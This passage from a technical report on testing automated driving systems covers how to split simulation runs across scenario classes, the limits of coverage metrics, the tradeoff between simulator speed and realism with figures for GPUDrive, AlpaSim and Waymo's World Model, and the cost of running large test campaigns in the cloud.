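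The hypothetical ADS from earlier, which crashes in 2% of close cut-ins, now has two other ways to crash:

| Class | Share of driving (Opᵢ) | Chance of a crash (θᵢ) | Crashes per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.949 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.95 |
| Cut-ins at 10 metres or more | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| Cut-ins under 10 metres | 0.001 | 1 in 50 | 20 |
| All driving | 1 | | 26 |

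Close cut-ins are a thousandth of the driving and cause about three-quarters of the crashes.

With 100,000 runs in total, the precision of the overall estimate depends on how many runs nᵢ each class gets. The estimate's variance is Σ Opᵢ² θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)/nᵢ. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) gives the split that minimizes this variance, with nᵢ proportional to Opᵢ times the standard deviation within the class, √(θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)).

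| Split of 100,000 runs | Ordinary driving | Cut-ins at 10 m or more | Cut-ins under 10 m | Standard deviation of the total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to driving | 94,900 | 5,000 | 100 | 16 |
| Equal | 33,333 | 33,333 | 33,333 | 5.9 |
| Optimal | 59,700 | 31,500 | 8,800 | 5.0 |

The proportional split has a 13% chance of producing no crashes in close cut-ins, in which case the tester would miss most of the risk. The optimal split still gives close cut-ins fewer than a tenth of the runs. Crashes in them are common enough that 8,800 runs measure the rate well, while a single crash in 59,700 runs of ordinary driving would add 16 per million to the estimated total.

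Those 59,700 runs would almost certainly contain no crashes. By the calculation in the previous section, the 95% upper bound would then be about 1 in 20,000, so ordinary driving could still account for as many as 48 crashes per million scenarios, nearly twice the true total for all driving. Lowering that limit to 1 per million would take 2.8 million crash-free runs, so the class that looks safest can need the most testing.

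The optimal split also depends on the failure rates the tester is trying to measure. *Simulation Model Calibration with Dynamic Stratification and Adaptive Sampling* (2024) starts with pilot runs and updates the split as results come in. This can badly misallocate runs when crashes are rare. A pilot of 1,000 runs per class would probably find about 20 crashes in close cut-ins and none elsewhere, and the formula would then assign every remaining run to close cut-ins. Setting a minimum number of runs for each class prevents this.

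### When the share of driving is wrong

Suppose close cut-ins make up one in 100 scenarios, ten times as many as the tester thought. They then cause 200 crashes per million scenarios, and the total is 206 instead of 26. If they make up one in 10,000, the total is 8. Running more simulations would not reveal either mistake, because it would only make the estimate of 26 more precise.

The correction has to come from road data. Measuring any rate to within 20% takes about 96 observed events, so a tester would need to record roughly 96,000 scenarios to find enough close cut-ins. Even then, the measured share of close cut-ins could be wrong for another city. It could also be wrong for the ADS itself, because a vehicle that leaves longer gaps than the recorded human drivers will meet a different mix of cut-ins.

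*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes storing these frequencies with each scenario in the scenario database. For each level of severity, a regulator would then set a maximum rate of harm that no functional scenario may exceed. However, a limit per scenario does not fix the total. A vehicle exactly at the limit in 24 scenarios causes 24 times the harm allowed in one, and splitting a scenario in two doubles the harm allowed.

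### Weighting individual tests

Qian and colleagues gave each test its own weight instead of sorting driving into classes. They began with about 300,000 random 15-second segments from SHRP 2, plus the crashes. After filtering, 55,920 ordinary segments and 90 crashes remained, each described by 48 features such as minimum speed and distance to the nearest vehicle. From these they chose 118 test cases in two steps:

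1. Select cases that differ from one another as much as possible, so that unusual situations get in.
2. Give each case a weight, so that the weighted set resembles the full pool.

The 118 selected cases included the six most extreme in the pool, and 77 of the 118 were further from the pool's centre than 99% of all segments. But Qian and colleagues had excluded single-vehicle crashes, so the set cannot be used to estimate how often an ADS would run off an empty road.

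The paper uses a hypothetical vehicle, not a real ADS, to show how the weights work. The vehicle fails five of the 118 cases. Its estimated crash rate is 0.0001 times that of human drivers if those five are rare situations with low weights, but 13.9 times the human rate if they are common situations with high weights. The score of 113 out of 118 therefore isn't enough to estimate the crash rate without the weights.

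Even the 13.9 is hard to take literally. Three of those five cases had weights above 0.02, so together they represent more than 6% of the pool. A vehicle that crashed in 6% of ordinary 15-second segments would crash about every four minutes, while the human drivers had one crash per 370,000 miles. The formula gives a much lower figure because it scales down every failure to correct for the over-sampling of crashes, including failures in ordinary driving, which was never over-sampled.

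As a check, Qian and colleagues scored the human drivers on the same cases. The ratio should have been 1 and came out at 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14. The result is consistent with 1, but the interval is so wide that 118 cases could not reliably distinguish a vehicle that crashes half as often as human drivers from one that crashes twice as often. The method looks more useful for choosing what to run on a test track, where each case is expensive, than for proving that a vehicle is safer than people.

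### Coverage

Testers who don't know how frequently situations occur often report coverage, the share of some set of situations that they have tested. UN Regulation No. 185 requires "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a page from Foretellix, which sells testing software.

Researchers disagree about what tests should cover. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications and found that 12 measured coverage of requirements, eight of scenarios and six of situations. *WM-Cov* (2026) notes that most methods assume a curated set of scenarios or a parameterised campaign. World models generate the scene as the vehicle drives, so there may be no predefined list of scenarios to measure coverage against.

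A set of scenarios can cover the full range of every parameter while testing few of their combinations. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage of each of five parameters after more than 1,000 scenarios. It divided the parameters into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins, so nine well-chosen scenarios would have been enough to put at least one test in every bin. The bins make 15,120 combinations, and 1,000 scenarios could have reached at most 7% of them.

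Counting combinations is stricter, but the measured coverage then depends on the size of the bins. If each of the four cut-in parameters has 10 bins, 10,000 tests can cover every combination, but with 20 bins each, the same number of tests can cover at most about 6%. Nothing about driving determines which bin size is right, and a vehicle that passes at 9 metres may crash at 6 metres even when both distances fall in the same bin.

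*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) measures coverage without bins. It multiplies the parameter ranges to get a total volume, then calculates the fraction of that volume that has been verified. This fraction falls quickly as parameters are added. Verifying 90% of each range covers 66% of the volume with four parameters and 35% with ten. The fraction also depends on the scale used. Gaps from 5 to 10 metres make up 11% of the range from 5 to 50 metres on a linear scale, but 30% on a logarithmic one.

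Testing every bin in a scenario list still does not give a failure rate. Suppose an ADS passes one test in each bin but would crash in a fifth of the scenarios in one of them. It had an 80% chance of passing the only test in that bin. The coverage report would be the same whether the bin contains one in a million scenarios or one in 100, but the fault would cause 0.2 crashes per million scenarios in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

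### Whether one test can stand for others

Coverage is useful only if passing a test is evidence of how the software would handle similar cases that nobody ran. Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that this often doesn't hold for driving software, which leaves the field without a valid coverage criterion. Such criteria are well established in the automatic checking of computer systems.

Their argument depends on two properties of an autopilot. A "rational" autopilot that passes a hard test also passes easier versions of it. A "determinate" one that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if the test started partway through. The researchers tested eight open autopilots, four modular and four end-to-end AI systems, on merging, lane changes and intersections.

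Five of the eight systems were not rational, meaning that they crashed in a situation easier than one they had already handled. Apollo did this in 3.9% of the lane-change tests, and all four end-to-end systems did it in at least one type of scenario. The systems could also react to irrelevant changes. For example, LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when the testers added a second car behind the first.

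None of the eight systems was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started a test at 27.5 metres per second than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. Some of this difference may come from starting the software mid-manoeuvre, without the history it would have on the road. But many simulated tests start this way, so the difference would still affect their results.

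Other researchers have developed coverage measures that work for narrower questions. *Full coverage test cases generating method for automated driving system* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% coverage of a logical scenario's parameter space, compared with 84.3% for random sampling and 86.5% for combinatorial testing. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) measures the data instead of the vehicle. According to *What Did I Learn?* (2025), the 2024 paper has two types of measure: how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of categories.

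De Gelder and colleagues could reach 100% coverage under certain conditions, using more than 200,000 scenarios from German motorways. Erratic software does not affect this result because they tested no software. They leave open how to measure whether the data themselves are complete.

The German PEGASUS project offered a broader reply. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the project's method as exploring parameterised scenarios in simulation, on proving grounds and on the road to support an argument that the tests cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). This makes the tests more systematic, but it does not answer the objection about what a pass means.

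If a tester draws scenarios at random from the operational distribution, the share that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability θ. This holds even if the failures are scattered unpredictably, because the estimate is valid whether or not similar scenarios have similar outcomes. But the method needs a very large number of runs. Li, Sifakis and colleagues put the required reliability at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which would take 300 million failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence. On 10,000 simulators running in real time, that is more than three years. They propose designing autopilots to be rational and determinate, so that a few critical tests can cover many easier ones, but they have worked this out only for simple conflicts with one crossing or merging vehicle.

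### Which kind of testing leaves a safer vehicle

The single-fault model from Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, also gives the expected failure rate after testing and repair. If the fault causes a failure in a random scenario with probability q, the failure rate falls to zero when testing exposes the fault and otherwise stays at q.

In mile-based testing, the chance that t random scenarios all miss the fault is (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure rate afterwards is

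q(1 − q)ᵗ

In scenario-based testing, the developer runs tᵢ tests in class i, and each has a chance dᵢ of exposing the fault. The expected rate is

q × ∏(1 − dᵢ)^(tᵢ)

The three classes above provide a case where each method wins. The developer has 3,000 runs, which scenario-based testing divides equally between the classes:

| Fault | Crashes per million scenarios before testing | Expected after mile-based testing | Expected after scenario-based testing |
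|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 2% of close cut-ins | 20 | 19 | Almost 0 |
| Crashes in 0.1% of ordinary driving | 949 | 55 | 349 |

In 3,000 randomly sampled scenarios, mile-based testing includes only about three close cut-ins, while scenario-based testing includes 1,000. Mile-based testing has a 94% chance of removing the close cut-in fault and a 6% chance of leaving all 949 crashes per million, so an average of 55 crashes per million remain. For the fault in ordinary driving, scenario-based testing wastes two-thirds of its runs on cut-ins.

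When the fault lies within one of n classes and the runs are split equally among them, scenario-based testing does better if that class makes up less than about 1/n of driving. The published paper's algebra is correct, but its last sentence on more common classes reverses the result.

A fault can also be spread over every scenario class, such as a failure to recognise pedestrians in dark clothing. Scenario-based testing then does better than mile-based testing only if its tests are more likely than random driving to expose the fault. Suppose the fault causes 100 crashes per million scenarios and the developer has 10,000 runs. Mile-based testing reduces the expected rate to 37 crashes per million scenarios. Testing with chosen scenarios that are twice as likely to expose the fault, perhaps because more of them take place at night, reduces it to 14. If the developer runs mostly daylight scenarios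 and this halves the chance of exposing the fault, the expected rate is 61.

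## Choosing a simulator: speed against realism

A simulator that gives the ADS an exact list of nearby pedestrians will never expose a fault in recognising pedestrians in dark clothing, however many scenarios the tester runs. Realistic camera images might expose it, but generating them takes far more computing power. Each level of simulation runs different parts of the driving software and misses different failures:

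| Level | What runs | What limits speed | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of a recorded drive | Perception and planning | The driving software | Consequences of the software's own actions |
| Object-level traffic | Planning and control | Physics, number of road users, driving software | Missed or late detections; skids, if the physics is simple |
| Sensor simulation | Perception, planning and control | Rendering and driving software | Failures caused by details that the images get wrong |
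| Learned world model | Perception, planning and control | Generating each frame | The same, and how often an event occurs |
| Vehicle computer in the loop | All the software, on its real hardware | The clock: it must run in real time | Failures caused by errors in the simulated inputs |

The levels overlap in practice. *NAVSIM*, a popular replay benchmark, has moved towards closed-loop testing. In its first version, the software plans once from recorded images and the benchmark follows that plan for a few seconds, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The second version adds a round of synthetic images that depend on what the software did in the first round.

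### Traffic as moving boxes

Object-level simulators reduce each road user to a box with a position, heading and speed, so one GPU can move thousands of them at once. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) reports a peak of 2.3 million agent steps per second. An agent step moves one road user, or agent, forward by one tick of the simulated clock. The researchers built GPUDrive to train driving programs by trial and error, which can take billions of steps.

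*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own simulator with GPUDrive, Waymax and MetaDrive. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from the simulation company Applied Intuition that adds pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights with little loss of speed.

| Simulator | Physics | Hardware | Agent steps per second | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
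| Waymax | Simple | RTX PRO 6000 | 64 million | Every agent at a scripted constant speed |
| GPUDrive | Simple | A100 | 2.3 million | All road users, including parked cars |
| GPUDrive | Simple | A100 | 200,000–500,000 | Controlled agents only, during training |
| TerraZero | Mostly simple | One server GPU | 1.3 million | During training |
| TerraZero | Mostly simple | Eight server GPUs | 2.8 million | During training |
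| SceneFactory | Rigid-body | RTX PRO 6000 | 19,250 | During training |
| MetaDrive | Rigid-body | RTX PRO 6000 machine, physics on the CPU | 1,390 | Random actions |

Simulators differ in speed partly because they model physics in different detail. The fastest use a "bicycle model", which treats a car as two wheels in line whose tyres never skid, while SceneFactory computes suspension and tyre contact 120 times per simulated second. Speed also depends on how the simulator is programmed. SceneFactory ran 127 times faster than an older simulator with the same physics engine because it processes all the vehicles together instead of looping through them one by one.

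Test conditions can matter even more. Wu and colleagues measured GPUDrive at 22,000 agent steps per second in their own set-up, about 1% of its peak. For Waymax, they list its developers' figure of 319,000, which is 0.5% of what Zhu and colleagues measured. Steps also vary in length. A step in SceneFactory is 1/30 of a second, while Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained one program with steps of 0.3 seconds, nine times as long.

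### From agent steps to miles

It is easy to turn GPUDrive's peak into an impressive mileage:

1. At 10 steps per simulated second, 2.3 million agent steps are 230,000 seconds of driving.
2. The GPU does this every second, so in an hour it simulates 230,000 hours of driving.
3. At 20 miles per hour, that is 4.6 million agent-miles an hour.

At this rate, one GPU would cover the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation for deaths in two and a half days. But these are not test miles for a production vehicle, and the total shrinks quickly when the count is restricted to miles that could be:

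| What counts | Miles per hour of computing |
|---|---|
| Every road user, including parked cars | 4.6 million |
| Only agents that have somewhere to go (200,000 steps per second) | 400,000 |
| Only one vehicle under test per scene, with about 11 such agents in each | 37,000 |
| One copy of a production planner that takes 0.05 seconds per decision | 40 |

The 0.05 seconds is an invented figure, but any real planner limits simulation speed in this way. GPUDrive is fast partly because small neural networks do the driving. A developer who uses production software instead has to wait for it at every step, and a faster simulator doesn't shorten that wait.

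The small networks also drive poorly. GPUDrive's trained agents reach their goals 95% of the time, which Kazemkhani and colleagues call far below human ability. They describe the agents as extremely aggressive. The simulator also has no proper concept of a lane.

Other agents do much better. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that agents from a system called Gigaflow reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a vehicle crashed or left the road. That is about six times as far as an American driver goes between police-reported crashes. But Gigaflow's agents were driving among copies of themselves, with exact information about every agent's position, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would do among human drivers.

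Reactive traffic can also create crashes that did not happen on the road. In benchmark results reported by Wu and colleagues, a controller that follows the human driver's recorded path through simulated traffic scored 86 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, while their own program scored 99. The human drivers presumably had very few real crashes, but the simulated cars were no longer where those drivers had seen them.

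### What simple physics hides

Zhu and colleagues trained two driving programs under the same conditions, except that one learned on simple physics and the other on rigid-body physics. They then tested each program on both:

| Trained on | Tested on | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | 100% | 3.4% |
| Simple | Rigid-body | 47.3% | 14.7% |
| Rigid-body | Rigid-body | 80.1% | 4.6% |
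| Rigid-body | Simple | 99.5% | 48.2% |

A developer with only the simple simulator would have seen a perfect score for a program that fails more than half the time when the car has suspension and tyres. In the last row, simplifying the physics instead made the program look worse, raising the collision rate tenfold. The researchers attribute this to the program steering against forces that were no longer there. But neither simulator is a reliable guide to a real car. Zhu and colleagues tuned their rigid-body car to match another simulated car, and they have not checked its tyre friction against measured braking.

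Some developers consider detailed physics less important. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, written with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, says that detailed vehicle dynamics are rarely the main constraint in testing driving algorithms. Li Auto wants its simulated car to stay within 0.2 metres of the planned path sideways and 0.5 metres lengthwise.

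Differences in the systems and scenarios help reconcile the two positions. Zhu and colleagues' programs set the throttle and steering directly, while Li Auto's software plans a path for a separate controller to follow, so the simulator's physics affects it less. A half-metre difference is unimportant in a cut-in at 40 metres, but it could decide the result at about 8 metres, where the EU rule begins to require a vehicle to avoid the crash.

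### Simulating what the sensors see

An object-level simulator normally gives the driving software data on cars that no camera could see, such as one hidden behind a lorry. GPUDrive can leave these cars out of the data by tracing rays from the vehicle to check what is visible. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) drew a simplified camera view for every agent, at up to 2 million images a second on one H100 GPU, enough for 500,000 agent steps per second. A program trained on these views learned to slow down where its line of sight ended. This kind of simulator can therefore reveal some failures caused by blocked views. But it draws each pedestrian as a plain block in a colour reserved for pedestrians, so it cannot reveal failures caused by dark clothing.

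Realistic images take much longer to render. According to Wu and colleagues, simulators like CARLA, which render a hand-built world with a game engine, run at tens of frames per second. The main alternative is neural reconstruction, which turns recordings from a real drive into a 3D scene that the simulator can render from wherever the simulated vehicle goes.

On one RTX 6000 Pro GPU, NVIDIA's reconstruction software builds 3.33 scenes an hour and renders 100 high-definition frames a second. A vehicle with six cameras that each take 10 frames a second needs 60 frames per simulated second, so the GPU can render at 1.7 times real time, or about 33 miles of city driving per hour, not counting the time the driving software takes. Building the scenes may soon stop being a bottleneck. *Instant NuRec* presents a model that reconstructs 10 to 20 seconds of driving in about 1.5 seconds.

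NVIDIA runs 4 million clip evaluations a day on this system. If the clips last 20 seconds, like those in its public dataset, and the vehicle averages 20 miles per hour, that is about 440,000 miles a day. At that rate, 275 million miles would take 20 months. The company builds 4,000 new scenes a day, so most evaluations must reuse earlier scenes.

Simulated images built from a recorded drive are least reliable when the vehicle leaves the recorded path, because the cameras never saw the scene from there. NVIDIA demonstrates its improvements with views from three metres to the left of that path. It also offers a generative model, Harmonizer, that cleans up the images. The cleaned-up images look obviously better, but NVIDIA warns that they are usually worse by measures of image quality and for the perception software, so they may make the test less realistic. Retraining Harmonizer on the cameras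 in question can fix this.

Li Auto reduces the problem by starting some tests on the original path, with the recorded images, then letting the driving software take over at a chosen moment. The images therefore stay close to real ones at the start of the manoeuvre, when the software has to detect the hazard.

### AlpaSim

NVIDIA's open-source simulator, AlpaSim, runs driving software in reconstructed scenes. It came with about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five hours of driving. At each step, one program renders the camera images, the driving software plans a path, and other programs handle the controller, the physics and the traffic. The user gets logs, scores and a video.

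Users can change the cameras, frame rate and number of runs per scene, or add an artificial delay. They can also replace any of the programs with their own. An update described in NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) made this easier and added support for more camera types.

Some driving software needs adapting before it will run in a simulator. *Lao Siji* (2026) tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that has no input for a route, so the simulator's navigation commands had to go through openpilot's input for requesting a turn.

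*FlashDrive* (2026) reports that accelerating a driving model cut the time for one AlpaSim simulation step from 1,150 to 463 milliseconds, including rendering. The challenge track that *Lao Siji* describes uses 10 steps per simulated second. At that rate, the faster version still runs 4.6 times slower than real time and covers about four miles of city driving per hour of running time. If the whole saving came from the driving model, the model had been taking up at least 60% of each step, so a faster renderer alone would not have helped much.

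In the challenge track, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements and do not react. *FlashDrive* reports a maximum distance from the recorded path of 22.4 metres in a test on 100 clips, compared with 20.0 metres for the original model. Both are much farther than the three metres in NVIDIA's demonstration, and simulated images that far from the path could be poor.

NVIDIA says that adding AlpaSim runs to real-world data reduced the variance of key real-world metrics by up to 83%, which in the best case is equivalent to having about six times as much road data. This is useful for reducing random error, but simulator bias needs separate checks against the road. In *What are the best tools for AV engineers* (2026), NVIDIA also reports a score of 0.81 for its own driving model on 910 scenarios. Such a score can help compare two versions of the software, but it does not measure how often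 either would crash.

### Waymo's SimulationCity and World Model

Waymo's SimulationCity, introduced in 2021, can simulate trips as long as an 11-hour lorry journey from Phoenix to Dallas, with details such as raindrops on the sensors and glare from the sun. Waymo said that as it ran more variations of a scenario, the mix of outcomes began to converge with the mix on real roads, but it gave no figures.

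In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar data. The company adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can control the simulation by setting the vehicle's driving actions, by changing the road layout and other road users' behaviour, or by asking in writing for snow or nightfall. The model can also take ordinary dashcam video and generate the data Waymo's own sensors would have recorded.

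Waymo says that, unlike reconstructions, the model stays realistic when the simulated vehicle departs from the recorded route. The announcement gives no measurements of accuracy or throughput. One caption describes an efficient version as "real-time", which would mean that each copy simulates about 20 miles of city driving per hour.

Waymo's examples of generated events include a tornado and an elephant in the road. If the ADS stops for the generated elephant, that is some evidence that it can cope with large, unfamiliar obstacles. But Waymo probably has few if any lidar recordings of elephants to compare with the generated data. If the model makes the animal easier to detect than a real one, the test could miss a failure. Generating an event also doesn't show how common it is.

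### Using the vehicle's own computer

A simulator that takes 463 milliseconds to compute a tenth of a second of simulated driving has to pause simulated time while the driving software runs. Software that is too slow for the road can therefore pass the test, unless the tester adds a realistic delay.

Computing delay matters under the EU cut-in rule. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the rule's threshold of about 8 metres assumes that emergency braking starts within 0.1 seconds. A vehicle whose computer takes 0.4 seconds to start braking needs more than 10 metres.

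To find such delays, testers connect the vehicle's actual computer to the simulator, which is called hardware in the loop. This can also expose overheating, memory problems and lost messages between components. The simulator has to run in real time, so each computer can test only 20 miles of city driving per hour. It makes sense to save this method for the final version of the software and for scenarios where a few tenths of a second matter.

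### Screening with a cheap simulator

A tester can combine levels by running many scenarios in an object-level simulator, then repeating the crashes and near misses with simulated sensors. This is efficient, but it misses failures that don't appear in the object-level simulator.

The hypothetical ADS from earlier crashes in 2% of close cut-ins, or 200 out of 10,000. In this example, the sensor simulator is treated as correct. Bad planning causes 120 of the crashes, and the object-level simulator flags them. In the other 80, the ADS detects the car too late or skids, but the object-level simulator shows a safe pass. The object-level simulator also flags 380 harmless scenarios.

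| Object-level result | Scenarios | Crashes with simulated sensors | Sensor runs | Crashes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 120 | 500 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 80 | 1,000, chosen at random | About 8 |

A tester who repeats only the flagged scenarios will estimate a crash rate of 1.2% instead of 2%. Randomly checking unflagged scenarios corrects this error, but more runs in the faster simulator will not. Eight crashes in 1,000 randomly checked scenarios imply about 76 in all 9,500 unflagged ones. Adding the 120 crashes from the flagged scenarios gives 196, or 1.96%.

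In this example, screening with the object-level simulator is very good for finding faults but slightly inefficient for measuring the crash rate. Suppose each 20-second scenario takes 10 seconds at the object level, as with the planner above, and 93 seconds with sensors, as at *FlashDrive*'s speed. The whole procedure then takes 66 hours on one machine and finds 128 crashes to study. Without screening, the tester could estimate the rate equally precisely in 58 hours by running about 2,250 randomly chosen cut-ins with sensors, but would find only 45 crashes.

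A more accurate fast simulator would reverse the second result. If it missed 10 of the 200 crashes instead of 80, about 7,000 random sensor runs, or 180 hours, would be needed to match the precision achieved in the same 66 hours.

The random check works in this example because close cut-ins are so dangerous. In ordinary driving, the same ADS crashes about once in a million scenarios. A thousand unflagged scenarios without a crash would show only that the fast simulator misses fewer than about 3,000 crashes per million. Testers do better to concentrate the checks on scenarios, such as wet roads or pedestrians at night, where the fast simulator leaves out something important, and then weight the results by how often those scenarios occur.

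## Running thousands of simulations in parallel: jobs, hardware and cost

The 66 hours of screening in the last example would ideally take a few minutes on 1,000 machines. On a real cluster, a group of networked computers that share a queue of work, programs take time to start, which costs money, and some runs never finish. The missing runs are a bigger problem for a safety claim because they may be the ones in which the vehicle would have crashed.

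### From a software version to a queue of jobs

A large campaign usually goes through these steps:

1. The tester freezes the versions of the driving software, simulator, maps and scoring program, so that every run tests the same thing.
2. Engineers package each program in a container, a file that holds the program and everything it needs to run on another machine.
3. A script expands each logical scenario into concrete ones and gives each a random seed, the number that determines all the "random" choices in the run.
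4. The tester submits the concrete scenarios to a queue as jobs.
5. A scheduler sends each job to a machine with enough free processors and memory.
6. The machine runs the scenario and copies the log to shared storage.
7. A scoring program checks the log for failures.
8. The tester reruns jobs that broke down, and engineers review the runs that the scorer flagged.

*Unlock large-scale autonomous driving simulations on AWS with IPG*, by Qi, Buldakov and colleagues, describes a commercial version for CarMaker, the simulator in the Graz cut-in test. The user enters a range and step size for each parameter, and the software writes the scenario files. Each job uses seven containers, one for CarMaker and six for driver-assistance functions such as emergency braking, so a team can update its own function without rebuilding the rest. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out the machines, packs the jobs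 onto them and shuts the machines down when the queue is empty. A job gets the status "Succeeded" when its program runs to the end, even if the simulated vehicle crashed.

NVIDIA's AlpaSim divides the work differently, among separate programs that can run in different data centres, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). While one run waits for its camera images, the driving software can work on another. Each program has to keep track of many runs at once because their requests can arrive out of order.

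In *Digital Twins in the Cloud*, Samak, Samak and colleagues (2025) ran a small campaign at Clemson University in which a simulated car had to brake for a broken-down vehicle in its lane. They tested every combination of four object-detection models, eight times of day and eight kinds of weather, running the 256 cases in eight batches of 32. They used two versions of the university's cluster, one with the PBS scheduler and one with Slurm, to show that the method did not depend on one scheduler.

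Each batch took three minutes, so the whole campaign ran for about 24 minutes. Samak and colleagues compare the three minutes with 1.6 hours for running one batch's tests in sequence. The 1.6 hours is 32 times three minutes, so the 32-fold speed-up is theoretical. They expect at least 25-fold in practice. Two of the models passed all 64 tests, while the smaller versions of the same models passed 55 and 27. These pass rates don't apply to real roads, because the tests included heavy snow as often as clear weather.

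An earlier project on the same cluster fell further short of the ideal speed-up. *Webots.HPC* (2021) ran 48 simulations at once but completed only 31 times as many in 12 hours as one personal computer (2,304 compared with 74). The cluster gave every job a fixed 15-minute slot, but the personal computer needed less than ten minutes per run. If the cluster's machines were equally fast, they were idle for about a third of each slot.

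### Keeping the machines busy

Starting the programs can take longer than the driving. In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) ran the open-source driving software Autoware on one desktop computer. It ran at 0.38 times real time with one other vehicle in the scene and 0.20 times with 16, although the processor and graphics card were only about half busy. They restarted both the simulator and Autoware between scenarios, and consider these restarts a bigger limit than computing power.

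Suppose a scenario takes 20 seconds and the programs take a minute to start. A machine that restarts them for every scenario spends only a quarter of its time simulating. Running 50 scenarios per start raises this to 94%, but data left over from one scenario, such as the driving software's record of a car that no longer exists, can then affect the next. A tester can check for this by running the same scenarios in a different order.

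Applied Intuition's *Cost-Efficient Simulation in the Cloud* (2024) describes another remedy, preparing one simulation while another is running. In the company's example, 1,000 parallel simulations complete 10,000 ten-minute scenarios in under two hours. This is correct, since ten scenarios run one after another take 100 minutes. A one-minute start for each scenario would add only 10% to that time, but it would quadruple the time needed for 20-second scenarios.

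Running several simulations on one machine uses its idle capacity, up to a point. *CosFly* (2026) did this with the simulator CARLA on a single graphics card:

| CARLA copies | Images per second | Restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.55 | Not given |
| 6 | 2.68 | 16 |

Going from four copies to six added 5% to the output, and one run was still missing after every retry.

Simulator crashes become routine as the number of copies grows. If each copy has a 1% chance of crashing in an hour, the chance that at least one of 100 crashes is 63%. *CaRL* (2025) trained driving software on more than 100 copies of CARLA and had to restart all of them whenever one crashed, which roughly doubled the training time. Test runs don't depend on one another in this way, so a test campaign should lose only one run to a crash. Richardson and Sprinkle (2025), in *High-Level Scenario Management For Parallel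 Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, studied CARLA at Vanderbilt University. They found that, because of poorly documented faults, CARLA needs extra software to run an arbitrary number of copies indefinitely, even though it appears to allow this on its own. They offer a framework and code for running the copies unattended.

Companies also have to decide how many machines to own. A customer story from AWS says the robotaxi company Zoox runs most simulations on its own cluster and rents machines when demand exceeds capacity. Slurm can send a job to either. Renting more than doubles the available processors, and Zoox says it can start 1,000 machines for a single job. The story is partly an advertisement, and Amazon owns both companies, but the arrangement makes sense for work that arrives in bursts.

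Zoox engineers use hundreds of hours of computing to validate a change to the driving controls. Running in real time at 20 miles per hour, 500 hours of simulation covers 10,000 miles. That may be enough to show whether a change broke something, but it is a tiny fraction of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation for deaths. The lorry developer Aurora has worked at a scale closer to that, with simulations that Datamation reported used hundreds of thousands of vCPUs (rented shares of a processor, usually half a core each) at once.

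### The price of 275 million miles

Running in real time at an average of 20 miles per hour, 1,000 copies of a simulation would together cover 480,000 miles a day. At that rate, they would take 573 days to cover 275 million miles without a death, and 50 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the death rate to within 20%.

gpu-cost.pages.dev's *AWS EC2 GPU rental pricing* (2026) gives a June price of $0.805 an hour for a small AWS machine with one NVIDIA L4 graphics card. With one simulation on each such machine, the budget looks like this:

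| Machines | Simulation speed | Time for 275 million miles | Cost | Time for 8.8 billion miles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 × real time | 7.8 years | $55 million | 251 years | $1.8 billion |
| 1,000 | Real time | 573 days | $11 million | 50 years | $354 million |
| 10,000 | Real time | 57 days | $11 million | 5 years | $354 million |
| 1,000 | 10 × real time | 57 days | $1.1 million | 5 years | $35 million |
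| 10,000 | 10 × real time | 6 days | $1.1 million | 6 months | $35 million |

Using ten times as many machines finishes the work in a tenth of the time for the same money, because AWS charges by the second, with a one-minute minimum (*Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*). Faster simulation saves both time and money. The first row is probably the most realistic for complete driving software with simulated sensors. Its speed matches Autoware's among 16 vehicles, which Ito and Azumi measured on a more powerful graphics card than the L4.

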